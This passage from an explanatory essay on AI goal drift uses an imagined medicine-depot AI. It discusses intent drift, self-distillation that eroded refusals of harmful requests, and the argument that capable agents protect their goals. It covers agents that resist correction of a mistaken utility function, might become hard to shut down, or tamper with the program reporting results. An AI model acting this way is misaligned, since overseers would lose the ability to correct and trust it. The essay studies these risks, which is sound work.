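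Hendrycks and his co-authors worry especially that systems could come to value power for its own sake, because power helps with so many tasks. A system that learned to value full shelves for their own sake might stop valuing them if it moved to a job without shelves. But control over resources would have accompanied success in nearly every job, so the association between control and success would keep growing stronger. They add that this kind of drift requires a system that keeps adapting after training. They expect future systems to do so, but they describe their discussion of goal drift as speculative.

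### A hundred small edits

A system can also move away from its goal without acquiring any new reward, through repeated changes to its code. People or the system itself may choose each edit for a good reason, such as speed, without choosing the edits' combined effect. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "intent drift" for successive updates that shift an agent's priorities away from its intended goals. One example is a research agent that begins to favour publishable findings over independent replication. Later updates may build on earlier mistakes, so small errors can accumulate.

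A calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Take 10,000 situations in which the depot's first program makes the correct decision, judged by punctual delivery. Each edit preserves 99 per cent of the correct decisions in the version before it, and no edit ever turns a wrong decision back into a correct one. After one edit, 9,900 decisions are correct, and after two, 9,801. The share is 90 per cent after ten edits and falls just below half after 69. After a hundred edits it is

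0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

so only about 37 per cent of the decisions are still correct.

Most of the fall comes from assuming that edits never correct earlier errors. If each edit also corrects 1 per cent of the wrong decisions, about 57 per cent of decisions are correct after a hundred edits, and the share eventually levels off at 50 per cent. If each edit corrects 9 per cent of the wrong decisions, the share never falls below 90 per cent.

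The result also depends on which decisions each edit spoils, and how many. In the calculation, every edit spoils a new 1 per cent of the decisions that are still correct. If all the edits instead affected the same few decisions, perhaps those about one rarely used vaccine, 99 per cent of decisions could still be correct after a hundred edits. If each edit spoiled a new 0.1 per cent, about 90 per cent would still be correct. Later edits could also do more damage than earlier ones if they build on code that is already wrong.

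Even the 37 per cent wouldn't show what the system is pursuing, because the calculation counts mistakes without identifying their cause. A depot system that still scores its plans by punctual deliveries, but uses a forecast ruined by a hundred edits, would make just as many bad decisions as one that had come to pursue full shelves.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses the same kind of arithmetic in a model of competing AI populations. If being aligned with humans puts one type of AI at a 5 per cent disadvantage in each generation, then after fifty generations its numbers relative to a self-directed rival fall to about 8 per cent of what they were (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077), even if no individual system changes. In the model, people can preserve alignment by continuing to offer benefits that favour aligned systems, which offsets some of the losses.

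Some experimental evidence shows a gradual loss over repeated updates. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained language models on their own answers. In each round, the same model served as both teacher and student, but only the teacher saw an extra cue, such as the word "Excellent". Training brought the student's answers closer to the teacher's, and the updated model became the teacher for the next round. The training prompts were twenty harmful requests, which the models initially refused or otherwise answered safely.

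When the cue was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the training answers, one model's compliance with harmful requests in a separate test rose from 26 to 94 per cent, and another's rose from 31 to 97 per cent. These figures come from the training stage with the highest combined score on two safety tests, so they are close to the worst point. Performance on control tasks such as mathematics didn't suffer, so an engineer who checked only the models' skills would have missed the change. Abdel Sadek and his co-authors also found that specially selected harmless prompts produced the effect but randomly chosen ones did not, so repetition alone was not enough to cause the drift.

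*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) found more stability when six language models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The wording changed, but honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing as stated values across 54 runs, including one with more than a hundred edits. Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped after one to three rounds. If each edit preserved 99 per cent of its correct decisions, 97 per cent would still be correct after three edits.

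His result concerns the wording of the prompts, which may differ from how the models behave. The edits also didn't change the underlying model, so the same trained model wrote every version and could put honesty back into the prompt whenever an earlier edit had dropped it. In the models that Abdel Sadek and his colleagues trained, each round changed the system that would teach the next one, and nothing outside the process restored what was lost.

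Stroganov tested whether the edits were improvements by comparing answers written under a new prompt with answers written under the prompt it replaced. This can show whether a single edit was good, but a long series of acceptable edits can still end far from the start. In the depot, a rule that accepts any edit preserving 99 per cent of the previous version's correct decisions would accept all hundred edits. Requiring 95 per cent of the original 10,000 decisions to remain correct would rule out the sixth edit, which leaves 94.1 per cent.

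Small samples make the comparison with the previous version even weaker. If an edit breaks 1 per cent of the decisions that version got right, an engineer who checks a hundred of them will find no errors about 37 per cent of the time.

The standard for the longer comparison should be the original goal, not the original program's behaviour. When the suppliers became reliable, sending out the reserve became the right decision, although the first program would have held it back. The test should therefore count punctual deliveries, because rewarding agreement with the first program would penalise that improvement. The test must also stay fixed, since a new version that sets its own definition of "on time" can pass every check by changing the definition. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) raises the same concern about a system that revises the procedure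 for choosing its successors. Guarantees that held for the old procedure have to be checked again for the new one.

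## What makes it true that a system pursues a goal

Counting a drifted system's wrong decisions can't show which goal it is pursuing. People use different criteria to decide that: the goal the system has on record, the goal that best explains its behaviour, how it would respond if its actions had different results, or the purpose someone made its code for. In easy cases these criteria all give the same answer, but after drift they often don't.

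### The record decides

On the simplest account, a system's goal is whatever the system represents as its goal. We could then find out what the depot AI pursues by reading the file that contains its goal.

This account explains how a system can fail at a goal, which is possible only if having the goal and achieving it are separate facts. In an online debate about AI preferences, one participant argued that a preference is an internal state and that its effects on the world are only evidence for it. The state could exist even if the effects never occurred, and an earthquake can have large effects without having any preferences. So when depot A holds boxes back because of a bad forecast, its full shelves don't show that full shelves are its goal.

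The hard case for this account is depot B, where the system never reads its goal file. In depot A, the goal file differs from a maintenance manual on the same computer because the system uses the file to choose actions. The system in depot B uses neither. If the manual's preface contained the same sentence as the goal file, nobody would call the preface a goal record, so a defender of this account has no better reason to call the unread sentence in the file the system's goal. The file's name isn't a reason either, since renaming the manual "goal" would then give the system a second goal.

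The obvious fix is to count only live records. Depot B then has no recorded goal, which seems right, but the record alone no longer settles what a system's goal is. Whether a record is live depends on the code that reads it, and so does what its words mean, as in the depot that redefined "on time".

Another reason for caution, from Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), is that putting a desire into words often forces people to be more specific than the desire was. Because people put many of their desires into words, they may mistakenly think of desires as sentences stored in the head. Someone who orders baked beans has no number in mind, and would be puzzled if the waiter asked how many. Similarly, a form that requires a delivery time might lead the depot's designers to write "by 9 a.m." when they only wanted the medicines there before the clinics got busy. If an AI with a built-in goal wrote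 the goal down, as Omohundro expects it to, the sentence might also be more exact than anything in the code, or simply wrong.

### Behaviour decides

Dennett's own account starts from three ways of predicting what an object will do. From the physical stance, one predicts from the object's material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes the object will work as intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

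According to Dennett, a system really does have beliefs and desires if this last strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail. He applies the strategy to people, clams and even a thermostat, and to a chess computer that leaves a knight alone because taking it would lead to the loss of a rook.

An observer who takes the intentional stance towards depot A might suppose that it wants punctual deliveries. Its full shelves then look odd, because it could deliver more punctually by releasing the reserve. The observer can explain them by supposing that the depot wrongly expects shortages. Under Dennett's rules, the observer should assume that most of the depot's beliefs are true and attribute a false one only with an explanation of how it arose. Here the explanation is that the supplier trucks were irregular in the first year. The observer can also predict that the depot would release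 the reserve if someone corrected the forecast.

The main advantage of this account is that it requires no access to the code. It works for people, whose brains we can't read like a file, and for systems whose goals are built in. But it may seem to make goals depend on the observer. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it.

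Dennett answers this worry with imaginary Martians, also described in *The intentional stance*, who can predict everything people do from physics alone, without treating anyone as having beliefs. He maintains that they would still miss the patterns in human behaviour that only the intentional stance reveals, and that these patterns are perfectly objective. So an observer has to adopt the stance to see the patterns, but doesn't invent them.

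A real pattern can still fit more than one goal. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a mathematical model of a system and its environment. An observer first chooses a "good set" of states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The system counts as a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the system and its environment never leave once they are in it. Any group of states inside the range 19 to 25 °C is also inside the range 15 to 30 °C, so a thermostat that regulates for the narrow range also regulates for every wider range that contains it. The definition does not single out the range the thermostat's designer intended. Virgo and colleagues accept that another observer might attribute different goals to the same system, although, like Dennett, they regard the patterns behind these attributions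 as real.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard collect problem cases for a measure proposed by other researchers. The measure counts a mouse as directed at cheese to the extent that "it is trying to get the cheese" predicts its choices. If the maze contains no cheese, no route is better than any other, so wandering at random fits the hypothesis as well as searching does. The measure assigns zero to any goal that a system can't affect, so a searching mouse and an idle one get the same score. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every route "succeeds".

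Even when there is cheese, the mouse might want that particular piece or any piece. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but their examples don't seem to require so strong a conclusion. An experimenter can swap one piece of cheese for another and see whether the mouse still goes to it, which rules out at least one candidate goal. Some candidates will always remain, but the same is true of explanations in most sciences.

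The debate about AI preferences raised the related problem of how to interpret odd behaviour. One approach infers preferences from behaviour by assuming that the system is rational. On this view, an AI that makes paperclips on some days and destroys them on others has a preference that depends on the day. The other approach defines preferences as what an ideal version of the agent would want if it understood itself and its situation better. On this view, a smoker who wishes she could quit is failing to do what she really wants.

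Both approaches have problems when applied to the depot. If we infer its preferences from its behaviour and assume that it is rational, any late delivery that a false belief can't explain shows that it cared about something else more. This rules out failing at its goal through poor reasoning. The ideal-self approach allows for such failures, but someone has to decide what the ideal depot would want. They would get punctual delivery if they started from the record, but might get full shelves if they started from the learned values, so the original disagreement returns.

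The same debate included a thought experiment about two machines that paint everything blue. When someone adds a button that alters human brains so that everything looks blue, one machine presses it and stops painting, while the other ignores it and keeps painting. Suppose that, across many such changes, the first machine always does whatever makes the most things look blue to people. Its instrumental goals change each time, but a single terminal goal explains them all. "It paints things blue" fully explains the second machine's behavior, and the person who proposed the example was unsure whether that machine had a goal at all.

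Before the button appeared, the two machines behaved identically. If they had different goals even then, a system's goal must depend partly on what it would do in situations that haven't arisen. Another example from the debate is an AI that builds a shell around the Sun to collect its energy. It might want there to be a Sun with a shell around it, or it might want the shell only if there is a Sun. Both goals lead to the same work as long as the Sun exists, but if there were no Sun, only the first would lead the AI to try to make a Sun.

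Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes that talk of goals is worthwhile when it groups behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all these cases and no others, so "it wants food" groups them in a way that physiology alone would not. A thermostat uses the same mechanism every time, so saying that it wants a warm room adds little. The second painter and depot B look more like the thermostat, because one fixed rule explains each of them.

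A comment on the forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* suggests judging a goal description by whether it predicts behaviour in new situations. The commenter adds that, to predict well, the description should mirror the processes that produce the behaviour as closely as possible. Following that advice requires examining the system's internals as well as its behaviour.

### Causal response decides

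The button distinguishes the two painters because it changes what their actions can achieve. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on this kind of change, defining an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. A firm is an agent, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

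Their main example is a mouse in the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice on the floor means that it ends up where it intended only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left reverses these numbers, and a mouse that has learned about the move will go left. If the ice instead got so bad that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, it would do best to choose left in order to end up on the right. A mouse with a mere habit of turning right would make neither change.

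This account can also separate terminal goals from instrumental ones. Suppose an experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. Once the mouse knows this, it no longer has a reason to adjust to changes in the ice, so its position was only an instrumental goal. It would still adjust to changes in what gets it the cheese, even if the cheese led to nothing further, so the cheese is a terminal goal.

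The same test would work on a depot AI suspected of intrinsification. The engineers would first arrange things so that full shelves no longer help deliveries, and let the system learn this. Then they would have the supplier send only half of each order. A system that kept stock only to help deliveries would have no reason to double its orders, so doubling them to keep the shelves full would be good evidence that it had come to pursue full shelves for their own sake. Devaluation tests on animals are similar, but they change the value of the reward instead of cutting the link between means and end.

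Systems that have stopped learning are the hard case. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't respond to a change in what its own action does, Kenton and colleagues say that it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewired heater, so they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't.

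They regard this as a discovery about simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. For depot B, it means that which goal the system pursues, if any, depends on where one draws its boundary. The stocking routine alone has no goal, but the routine together with its training pursues punctual delivery, because the training would have produced a different routine if full shelves had delayed deliveries in the first year. Neither boundary implies that the depot pursues full shelves, which is what a clinic manager would probably conclude from watching the vans.

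Kenton and his co-authors accept that what counts as a decision or a goal also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out what an agent ultimately values but includes the steps just before it, the method labels those steps as what the agent values. An engineer who tracked the depot's stock but not its deliveries would conclude that even depot A wanted stock for its own sake.

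The same goes for the level of detail. One of their examples is a learning system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model, the actor's goal is to follow the critic's advice and the critic's goal is to be accurate, so neither has reward as its own objective. In a coarser model that treats the two parts as one agent, the agent's goal is to get reward. A depot AI with separate modules for forecasting and dispatching could likewise have one goal as a whole while its modules have different ones.

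Finally, the proof that the method finds the right agents and goals assumes that agents always choose the best policy available to them, and drifted systems often won't. If depot A were very slow to revise its forecast, it would keep holding boxes back long after the change, just as depot B does. An experimenter who stopped observing too soon would wrongly conclude that depot A had no goal.

### History decides

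A failing heart is still for pumping blood. The philosopher Ruth Millikan has developed this idea into a theory of proper functions. Roughly, a thing's proper function is the effect it was selected or designed to have, even if it no longer has that effect. On this account, code is for whatever its makers wrote it to do, or for whatever effect led a learning process to keep it.

The purpose of the stocking routine in depots B and D is then to get medicines to clinics on time, and the routine is failing at it. This explains why the engineers can call the routine faulty even though it runs exactly as written every morning. It also fits the idea of drift, which involves comparing what code does now with the goal it originally served.

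Philosophers have discussed a coin tester in an American drinks machine that accepts US quarters. It would also accept certain Panamanian quarter-balboas, which American mints struck from the same stock, but in the United States accepting one is a mistake. Now suppose the tester goes to Panama with nothing inside it changed. If a drinks company there chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, then from the first coin on, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. If the tester ended up there by accident, it has no new purpose until someone in Panama decides to use it.

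So the history that counts may be recent, and it isn't always clear which part of it counts. Suppose the depot's managers keep the stocking routine because they've noticed that full shelves impress inspectors. By the standard of the coin tester, the routine is now for impressing inspectors, even though its code hasn't changed. If the system has started to reward itself for full shelves, its own learning may also be selecting code for a new purpose.

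What something is for can also differ from what it pursues. Natural selection shaped people in ways that helped their ancestors pass on genes, but someone who decides not to have children isn't failing at her own goal. The history account may therefore explain what a routine is for without explaining what the system containing it pursues. This difference is easy to miss in a simple routine, which pursues nothing beyond what it is for, but it matters more in a planner that can think up new ways to reach a goal nobody selected.

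*A Matter of Time* (2026) grounds the most basic kind of biological goal-directedness in an organism's present organisation rather than its history. This organisation leads the organism to compensate for disturbances and maintain the conditions for its own survival. A target set by a designer is not enough. The account fits a bacterium well, but a depot's software would run just as smoothly if no van ever left. By this standard, none of the four depots has a goal of its own, so the theory doesn't help us decide whether the goal is punctual delivery or high stock.

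### Two warehouses with the same code

Suppose a health ministry builds a warehouse to hold medicines in case of an epidemic. Its engineers want full shelves and write a routine to keep them full. By coincidence, the routine matches line for line the one that years of drift have produced in depot D. Neither system has a goal record, and both have the same equipment.

If the record determines a system's goal, neither system has one. If behaviour determines it, any goal that fits one system fits the other, because they do the same things in every situation. On the history account, the depot is failing to deliver punctually and the ministry's warehouse is succeeding in keeping stock high. The causal account gives the same result for both routines when it is applied to them alone. When it is also applied to the processes that created them, it gives the same results as the history account, because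 each team would have ended up with different code if different actions had served its aim.

A system's history can be relevant even under Dennett's intentional stance. He tells the observer to work out what a system ought to believe given its situation and its *purpose*, and the observer may need to ask its makers what that purpose was. But he judges an attribution by how well it predicts the system's behavior. The two systems would respond identically to any order, delay or shortage, so their different origins can't make any prediction about them more accurate.

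If someone swapped the two computers overnight, neither the clinics nor the ministry would notice. The difference still matters to whoever maintains the systems, because the same growing pile of boxes is a fault in the depot and good service in the ministry's warehouse. It also matters for longer forecasts that include how people react, because clinics will complain about the depot until an engineer changes its code, while the ministry's engineers will be content to leave theirs alone.

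### Verdicts on the four depots

The four accounts give these verdicts on the original cases:

| Depot | The record decides | Behaviour decides | Causal response decides | History decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: original record, in use | Punctual delivery | Punctual delivery, with a false belief about shortages | Punctual delivery | Punctual delivery |
| B: original record, unread | Punctual delivery if an inert record counts; otherwise no goal | High stock, at most | No goal for the routine alone; punctual delivery if its training is included | Punctual delivery, and failing |
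| C: rewritten record, in use | High stock | High stock | High stock | Depends on the reason for the rewrite |
| D: no record | No goal | High stock, at most | Same as B | Punctual delivery, and failing |

The agreement about depot A is slightly fragile. An observer who sees only ordinary mornings could just as well conclude that the system's goal is high stock, until a corrected forecast shows otherwise. The agreement disappears if the system has come to interpret "on time" as "as soon as the reserve allows". The wording of the record and the system's history then still support punctual delivery as the goal, but its behaviour and responses to change show that it puts the reserve first.

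The accounts disagree about Depot B because each looks at a different part of the case. The sentence in the file, the boxes on the shelves and the training that produced the routine are all real, but they don't match. The disagreement between behaviour and causal response is the most interesting, since both are supposed to help with prediction. "High stock" correctly predicts that the depot will hold boxes tomorrow, but wrongly implies that it would replace a supplier it had lost. The "at most" in the table reflects this. The description is useful on familiar mornings, but it misleads when the morning is unfamiliar, and knowing the routine is then more helpful.

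In depot C, only the history account leaves any doubt. If the designers rewrote the record because they wanted a reserve warehouse, the system's purpose has changed. If a faulty update garbled the file, nobody selected the new goal, and the system's purpose is still to deliver medicines. In both cases it will plan to keep stock high, so anyone who wants to predict its behavior should say that it pursues high stock, whatever its purpose.

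Depots B and D differ in whether they pursue the goal only if an inert record can help make it true that a system pursues a goal. Testing whether the system restores a deleted goal wouldn't distinguish them either, because neither routine would write the sentence again.

### Whether the original goal still has any influence

One argument seems to show that the original goal is irrelevant. A system's next action depends on its present state and on what happens to it from now on. The goal it had last year can no longer influence it, so only the current goal matters.

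The model that Virgo and colleagues use makes the first step of this argument precise. Call the agent's state *x* and the input from its sensors *s*. One function, *r*, determines the action from the state, and another, *u*, determines the next state:

action = r(x)

next state = u(x, s)

Neither formula includes earlier states. Two systems with the same functions, present state and inputs will therefore take the same action today, be in the same state tomorrow, and continue to match from then on, so no test could tell the depot's computer from the ministry's. If the functions involved chance, the two systems would have the same probability of taking each action, though their actions could differ.

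The original goal can still have effects through the traces it leaves in the present state, and it has left many in the depot. The out-of-date value beside "hold" in the table system was one. Another is the routine in depot D, which is there because deliveries mattered when the system was learning. Deleting the file removed only one of these traces.

The argument also replaces "the present state" with "the current goal", which is only part of that state. The state consists of the goal record, *g*, and everything else, *c*, including the forecasts, routines and learned values. The action is r(g, c), so the goal record alone would determine what the system does only if changes to *c* made no difference.

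In depot A they do. On the earlier figures, holding a box back is worthwhile only when the chance of a shortage is above 20 per cent (1 ÷ 5), so correcting the forecast would send the box out without any change to the record. In depot B, changing *g* has no effect, while changing *c* can empty the shelves. On this argument, what a system pursues therefore depends on its whole current state, including all the code that has drifted.

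Someone could avoid this by defining "current goal" as whatever parts of the system's present state determine what it pursues. The claim that a system's current goals determine what it will pursue would then be true by definition. But nobody could use that claim to predict anything without first examining the code, and an engineer who had read only the record would not know the system's current goal.

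The present state that matters may also include things outside the machine. In the model, the environment has its own state, which helps determine what the agent's sensors detect next. If the depot's designers have kept their original instructions and use them to retrain the system every month, the original goal still affects the system, even if no trace of that goal remains in its memory. The depot's system and the ministry's warehouse system could then start with identical code and differ within a month.

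None of this refutes the history account. Its defenders can agree that the past affects a machine only through what it leaves behind, because their claim is about what code is for. Two identical machines can have different purposes, just as two identical coin testers can. History is also useful evidence when nobody can inspect the machine's whole state. An engineer who knows that the stocking routine developed during a year of shortages can guess, without reading the code, that it will do badly once the suppliers improve.

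On a more promising defence of the current goal, the rest of the code matters today but should matter less and less. A capable system could use its record to find and correct forecasts and routines that no longer serve its goal, so that *c* would gradually come to fit *g*. This requires a live record and a system that notices and corrects such errors before drift or an update changes the record itself.

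## Whether an agent will act to keep its current goal

A capable system can use its goal record to correct its code only as long as it still has that record. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that such a system would protect its goal even if nobody had designed it to. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent chooses between its options by how well each one serves its current goal.
2. If its goal changes, its future self will pursue the new goal and will usually achieve less of the current one.
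3. Keeping the goal therefore usually serves the current goal better than letting it change.
4. The agent will therefore act to prevent the change.

Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against what it originally wanted. Caring about books is therefore enough reason for the agent to resist the change in advance, even if it doesn't care about its goals themselves.

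In the usual human example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to commit murder. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die and foresees that he would kill people after taking it. People do knowingly change their values, for instance by travelling or starting a family, but they rarely expect to end up opposing what they care about most.

The same reasoning applies to a machine without moral feelings. Suppose an AI's utility function counts paperclips, and the AI is considering switching to one that measures stored energy. It predicts that by the time it has used up the galaxy, it will have 10³⁰ paperclips and 10³⁰ megajoules of stored energy if it switches, or 10³² paperclips if it refuses. Its current function counts only paperclips, so refusing scores a hundred times as high. It may still store energy to run its factories, but only as a means of making paperclips.

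An AI that wants paperclips gains nothing from a high score on another utility function. Unlike the pointer agent described earlier, it would have no reason to adopt whichever function would give it the highest score, even if it could read its own code and compare them.

Bostrom concludes that the agent has a reason to prevent the change, but other reasons could outweigh it. Omohundro predicts that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions unless their designers counteract the tendency. Bostrom also considers the agent's reason to keep its goal more fundamental, in a sense, than its reason to survive, because software can copy itself. If someone deleted the depot AI and started an exact copy, deliveries would be just as punctual, but they would be much less punctual if the same machine kept running with a different goal.

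### Three ways to evaluate a change of goal

Everitt and colleagues put the argument into mathematical form and found that it fails for some agents. In their model, an action can change the agent's policy as well as its utility function. The value of an action, *Q*, is the expected utility of the next step plus the value, *V*, of everything after it, multiplied by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. They compare three agents, which calculate this value differently:

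hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]

ignorant: Q = E[uₜ + γVₜ(π)]

realistic: Q = E[uₜ + γVₜ(πₜ₊₁)]

*E* is the expected value according to the agent's own beliefs. The agent's utility function is *u*ₜ now and will be *u*ₜ₊₁ after the action, and its policy is π now and will be πₜ₊₁ then. The subscript in *V*ₜ means that the agent scores the whole future by its present utility function.

The hedonistic agent is the pointer agent, which scores each later step by the function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their present function throughout. The ignorant agent assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions, whereas the realistic agent takes into account that a changed policy will choose differently.

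Take the depot AI's earlier choice between making 96 punctual deliveries a month and switching to a function that always returns 100. The switch would leave it with no reason to send out vans from next month. Over two months, without discounting, the agents score their options like this:

| Agent | Leave the function alone | Replace it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 96 + 96 = 192 | 100 + 100 = 200 | Replaces it |
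| Ignorant | 96 + 96 = 192 | 96 + 96 = 192 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 96 + 96 = 192 | 96 + 0 = 96 | Leaves it alone |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, no policy is better than always choosing a utility function that gives every outcome the maximum utility of 1. If γ is 0.9, this earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest total possible. After the change, the agent receives maximum utility whatever it does. In the worst case, its only aim is to survive and keep receiving that utility, which could make it hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down.

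The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal, so it may damage itself by accident. In the depot, it would run a command that changed its goal if the command also freed enough computing time for one extra delivery, although the formal model gives modifications no such side benefits. Everitt and his co-authors expect designers to build ignorant agents when they picture an agent as separate from its world, so that its actions never affect the agent itself.

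An agent can apparently be very good at pursuing a goal without trying to protect it. A critic of Omohundro in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* points out that chess programs have a simple goal and play better than any human, yet don't show the drives Omohundro predicts, and wouldn't even with unlimited computing power. They model only the board, so they can't foresee the effects of a change to their own code.

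Everitt and his co-authors prove that every policy the realistic agent adopts by modifying itself will still act optimally by the agent's first utility function. Suppose a new policy would make a mistake after one possible observation, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, and the mistake would mean 50 fewer deliveries. That lowers the policy's expected value by 0.05 deliveries. The agent always takes the best available option, and it could keep a policy that doesn't make the mistake, so it rejects the new one. The same argument applies at every later step.

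In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard had already shown that an agent would not modify its utility function, but he let the agent change itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and show that a realistic agent will still make only harmless changes. Tie-breaking matters because ties expose the ignorant agent to accidents.

The theorem covers the agent's behaviour, but not necessarily its goal record. A realistic agent can rewrite itself as long as it expects the results to be at least as good, so the depot AI could disconnect its record, as in case B, if it expected the stocking routine to do the job equally well.

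The theorem also guarantees safety only by the standard of the first utility function. If the designers made a mistake in that function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted the agent to keep revising its utility function as it learned, it may modify itself to stop learning. The theorem doesn't cover changes to the evidence either, so a chess agent that leaves its utility function alone might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

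### Whether the agent has one goal to keep

All this assumes that the agent judges its options, including changes to itself, by a single goal. Omohundro supports this assumption with a theorem from economics. An agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility can lose resources without gaining anything by its own standards. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $100 and she starts in Chicago, she can pay to go to New York, then to Memphis, and then back to Chicago, ending up $300 poorer. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for such weaknesses and remove them, if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

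But an agent's preferences can be consistent on any given day and still change from one day to the next. A depot AI that wants punctual deliveries on weekdays and full shelves at weekends, for example, would send boxes out on Friday and pay to bring them back on Saturday. Bostrom also doubts that agents have a general reason to remove every inconsistency. In his example, an agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it doesn't expect to meet one, it may do better to save the effort of fixing its beliefs.

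Critics in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* argue that people pursue goals only within limits. Someone who wants to make dinner and finds the cupboard empty doesn't kill and eat the neighbour. A defender of Omohundro, who argued that agents will try to preserve their goals, answers that such limits can go into the utility function as penalties. But any behaviour fits some utility function, so finding one doesn't help predict whether an agent will resist a change. The preservation argument works only if the agent uses its goal to evaluate changes to itself.

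In an online debate about fixed goals, one participant accepted that an agent built around a permanent final goal would protect it, but asked why such an agent would arise. One answer was that agents with unstable goals tend to stabilise themselves. For example, if Alice turns into a werewolf with very different goals at every full moon, human Alice will want to cure herself or chain the werewolf up as soon as she can. The werewolf has a similar reason to get rid of human Alice. They might instead agree on a permanent compromise, because both lose when they keep undoing each other's work.

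This makes it plausible that a capable system's goals would eventually settle, but does little to show that they would settle on the original goal. Alice wants stable goals at every phase of the moon, but at different phases she wants to keep different goals. The outcome depends on which version of her first gets the power to change the other, or on the bargain they make.

The forum post quotes a similar prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He describes an AI that improves itself haphazardly, with some drift in its values, until it is smart enough to guarantee that further improvements will preserve them. Its values then freeze forever. If the depot AI reached this stage after it had come to value full shelves for their own sake, it would protect that goal and see a later attempt to restore the goal of punctual delivery as a murder pill.

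Other participants in the debate doubted that learning systems would ever settle on one goal. They expected such systems to have many values, each of which matters only in some situations. For example, a person with ordinary rules about kindness and stealing may find that those rules don't help her choose between two charities. She might then adopt a utilitarian principle for charities but refuse to let it override her rule against stealing. She is protecting her existing values by restricting the new one, but her values as a whole have still changed.

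Some AIs are also designed to remain uncertain about what their goal should be. Such an AI might treat its utility function as an estimate of what people want, and revise it whenever it gets better evidence. A defender of the preservation argument can say that the AI's fixed goal is to do what people want, and that only its beliefs about what they want change. The AI would then have a reason to protect its learning process, but not any particular estimate. An engineer who found "keep stock high" in such a system's memory could not assume that the system would resist having it corrected.

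### When the goal itself recommends a change

Sometimes the best way to serve a goal is to adopt a different one. Omohundro gives the extreme example of an agent that is rewarded for every moment its stored utility function equals zero. It would do best to change that function to zero, but he doubts that anyone would want to build such an agent. Bostrom gives more ordinary examples, such as an agent whose goal is to become more compassionate. Similarly, someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake later, even if she doesn't particularly like children now.

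An agent may also delete part of its goal because storing it takes too many resources. Suppose one clause in the depot's utility function concerns a rare vaccine, and the system estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the clause will matter. If it would save five deliveries when it matters, its expected benefit is 0.0005 deliveries a year. If storing and processing the clause uses resources that could otherwise provide 0.01 deliveries a year, deleting it is the better choice. But if the system has badly underestimated the chance of needing the vaccine, it mistakenly deletes a useful part of its goal, and the shorter utility function no longer counts the loss.

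Other agents can give an agent a much stronger reason to change its goal. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the observation that an agent might make itself want revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and show this to its opponents so that they don't attack. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this idea at length in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They say that an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better by its current one. They think this will usually happen only if the agent cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

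An agent may have reason to change its goal because others may respond to the goal itself as well as to the agent's behaviour. If they responded only to behaviour, the agent could keep its old goal and act as though it had the new one. Miller and colleagues give the example of a villain with a brain scanner who threatens to shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you really change what you want.

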